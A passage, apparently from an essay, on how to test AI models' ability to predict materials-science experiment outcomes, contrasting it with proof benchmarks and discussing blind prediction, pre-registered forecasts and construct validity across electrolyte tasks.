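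Materials science has no equivalent of First Proof. A referee can check a proof by reading it, but can't tell from a predicted strength of 328 MPa alone whether the prediction is right. A random ranking of four alloys has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect, while nobody writes a correct ten-page proof by luck. A computer can also check thousands of attempted proofs and keep the one that works. Finally, the contributors to First Proof knew that each problem had a solution, but an experiment's outcome may not be predictable from the information in the question.

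One verified proof of an open problem shows that AI can do at least some research-grade mathematics, and this conclusion needs no margin of error. Claims about prediction need hundreds of items because they concern how often a model is right. Measuring a model's reliability in mathematics also takes hundreds of problems. A list of ten successes doesn't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

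### Predictions recorded before the experiment

Scientists have long used blind prediction. Tu and colleagues point to CASP, in which research groups predict protein structures while the organisers withhold the measured ones, and SAMPL, which does the same for how strongly molecules bind. The language model tests described here are mostly weaker. Even Tu and colleagues' 16 unpublished tasks use experiments that the laboratories had finished before the agents made their predictions.

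That is enough to prevent leaks, but it lets the test-makers choose tasks after seeing the results. In their published tasks, Tu and colleagues avoided experiments whose results simply rose or fell as one condition changed, because a model could score well by extending the trend. This is reasonable, but it makes a rule such as "hotter is stronger" look less useful than it would be in a laboratory, where some trends are simple.

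Wu and colleagues have begun to collect predictions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, in a set called the Time Capsule. They don't use it to measure accuracy, but one of the questions already has an answer. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This was a real forecast, but it concerned progress in AI rather than a laboratory result.

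A similar test in materials science would be easy to design. A laboratory could list 40 alloys it intends to make, and models and specialists in those alloys could rank them by expected strength and give their rankings to a third party. Staff who hadn't seen the rankings would then make all 40 and measure each several times. Making only the alloys a model ranked highest would be cheaper, but it couldn't show whether the lower-ranked ones were worse.

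Even then, the 40 alloys would amount to one task on one material. Tu and colleagues' results on electrolytes show why that isn't enough. All thirteen agents ranked the liquids by conductivity almost perfectly, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked liquids from the same series by the range of voltages each could withstand, no agent scored above 0.07. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that tests of one ability should agree with one another if they measure it. By that standard, "predicting the properties of electrolytes" isn't yet a single ability, and a laboratory that tested only conductivity would have been badly misled about how well the agents could do it.
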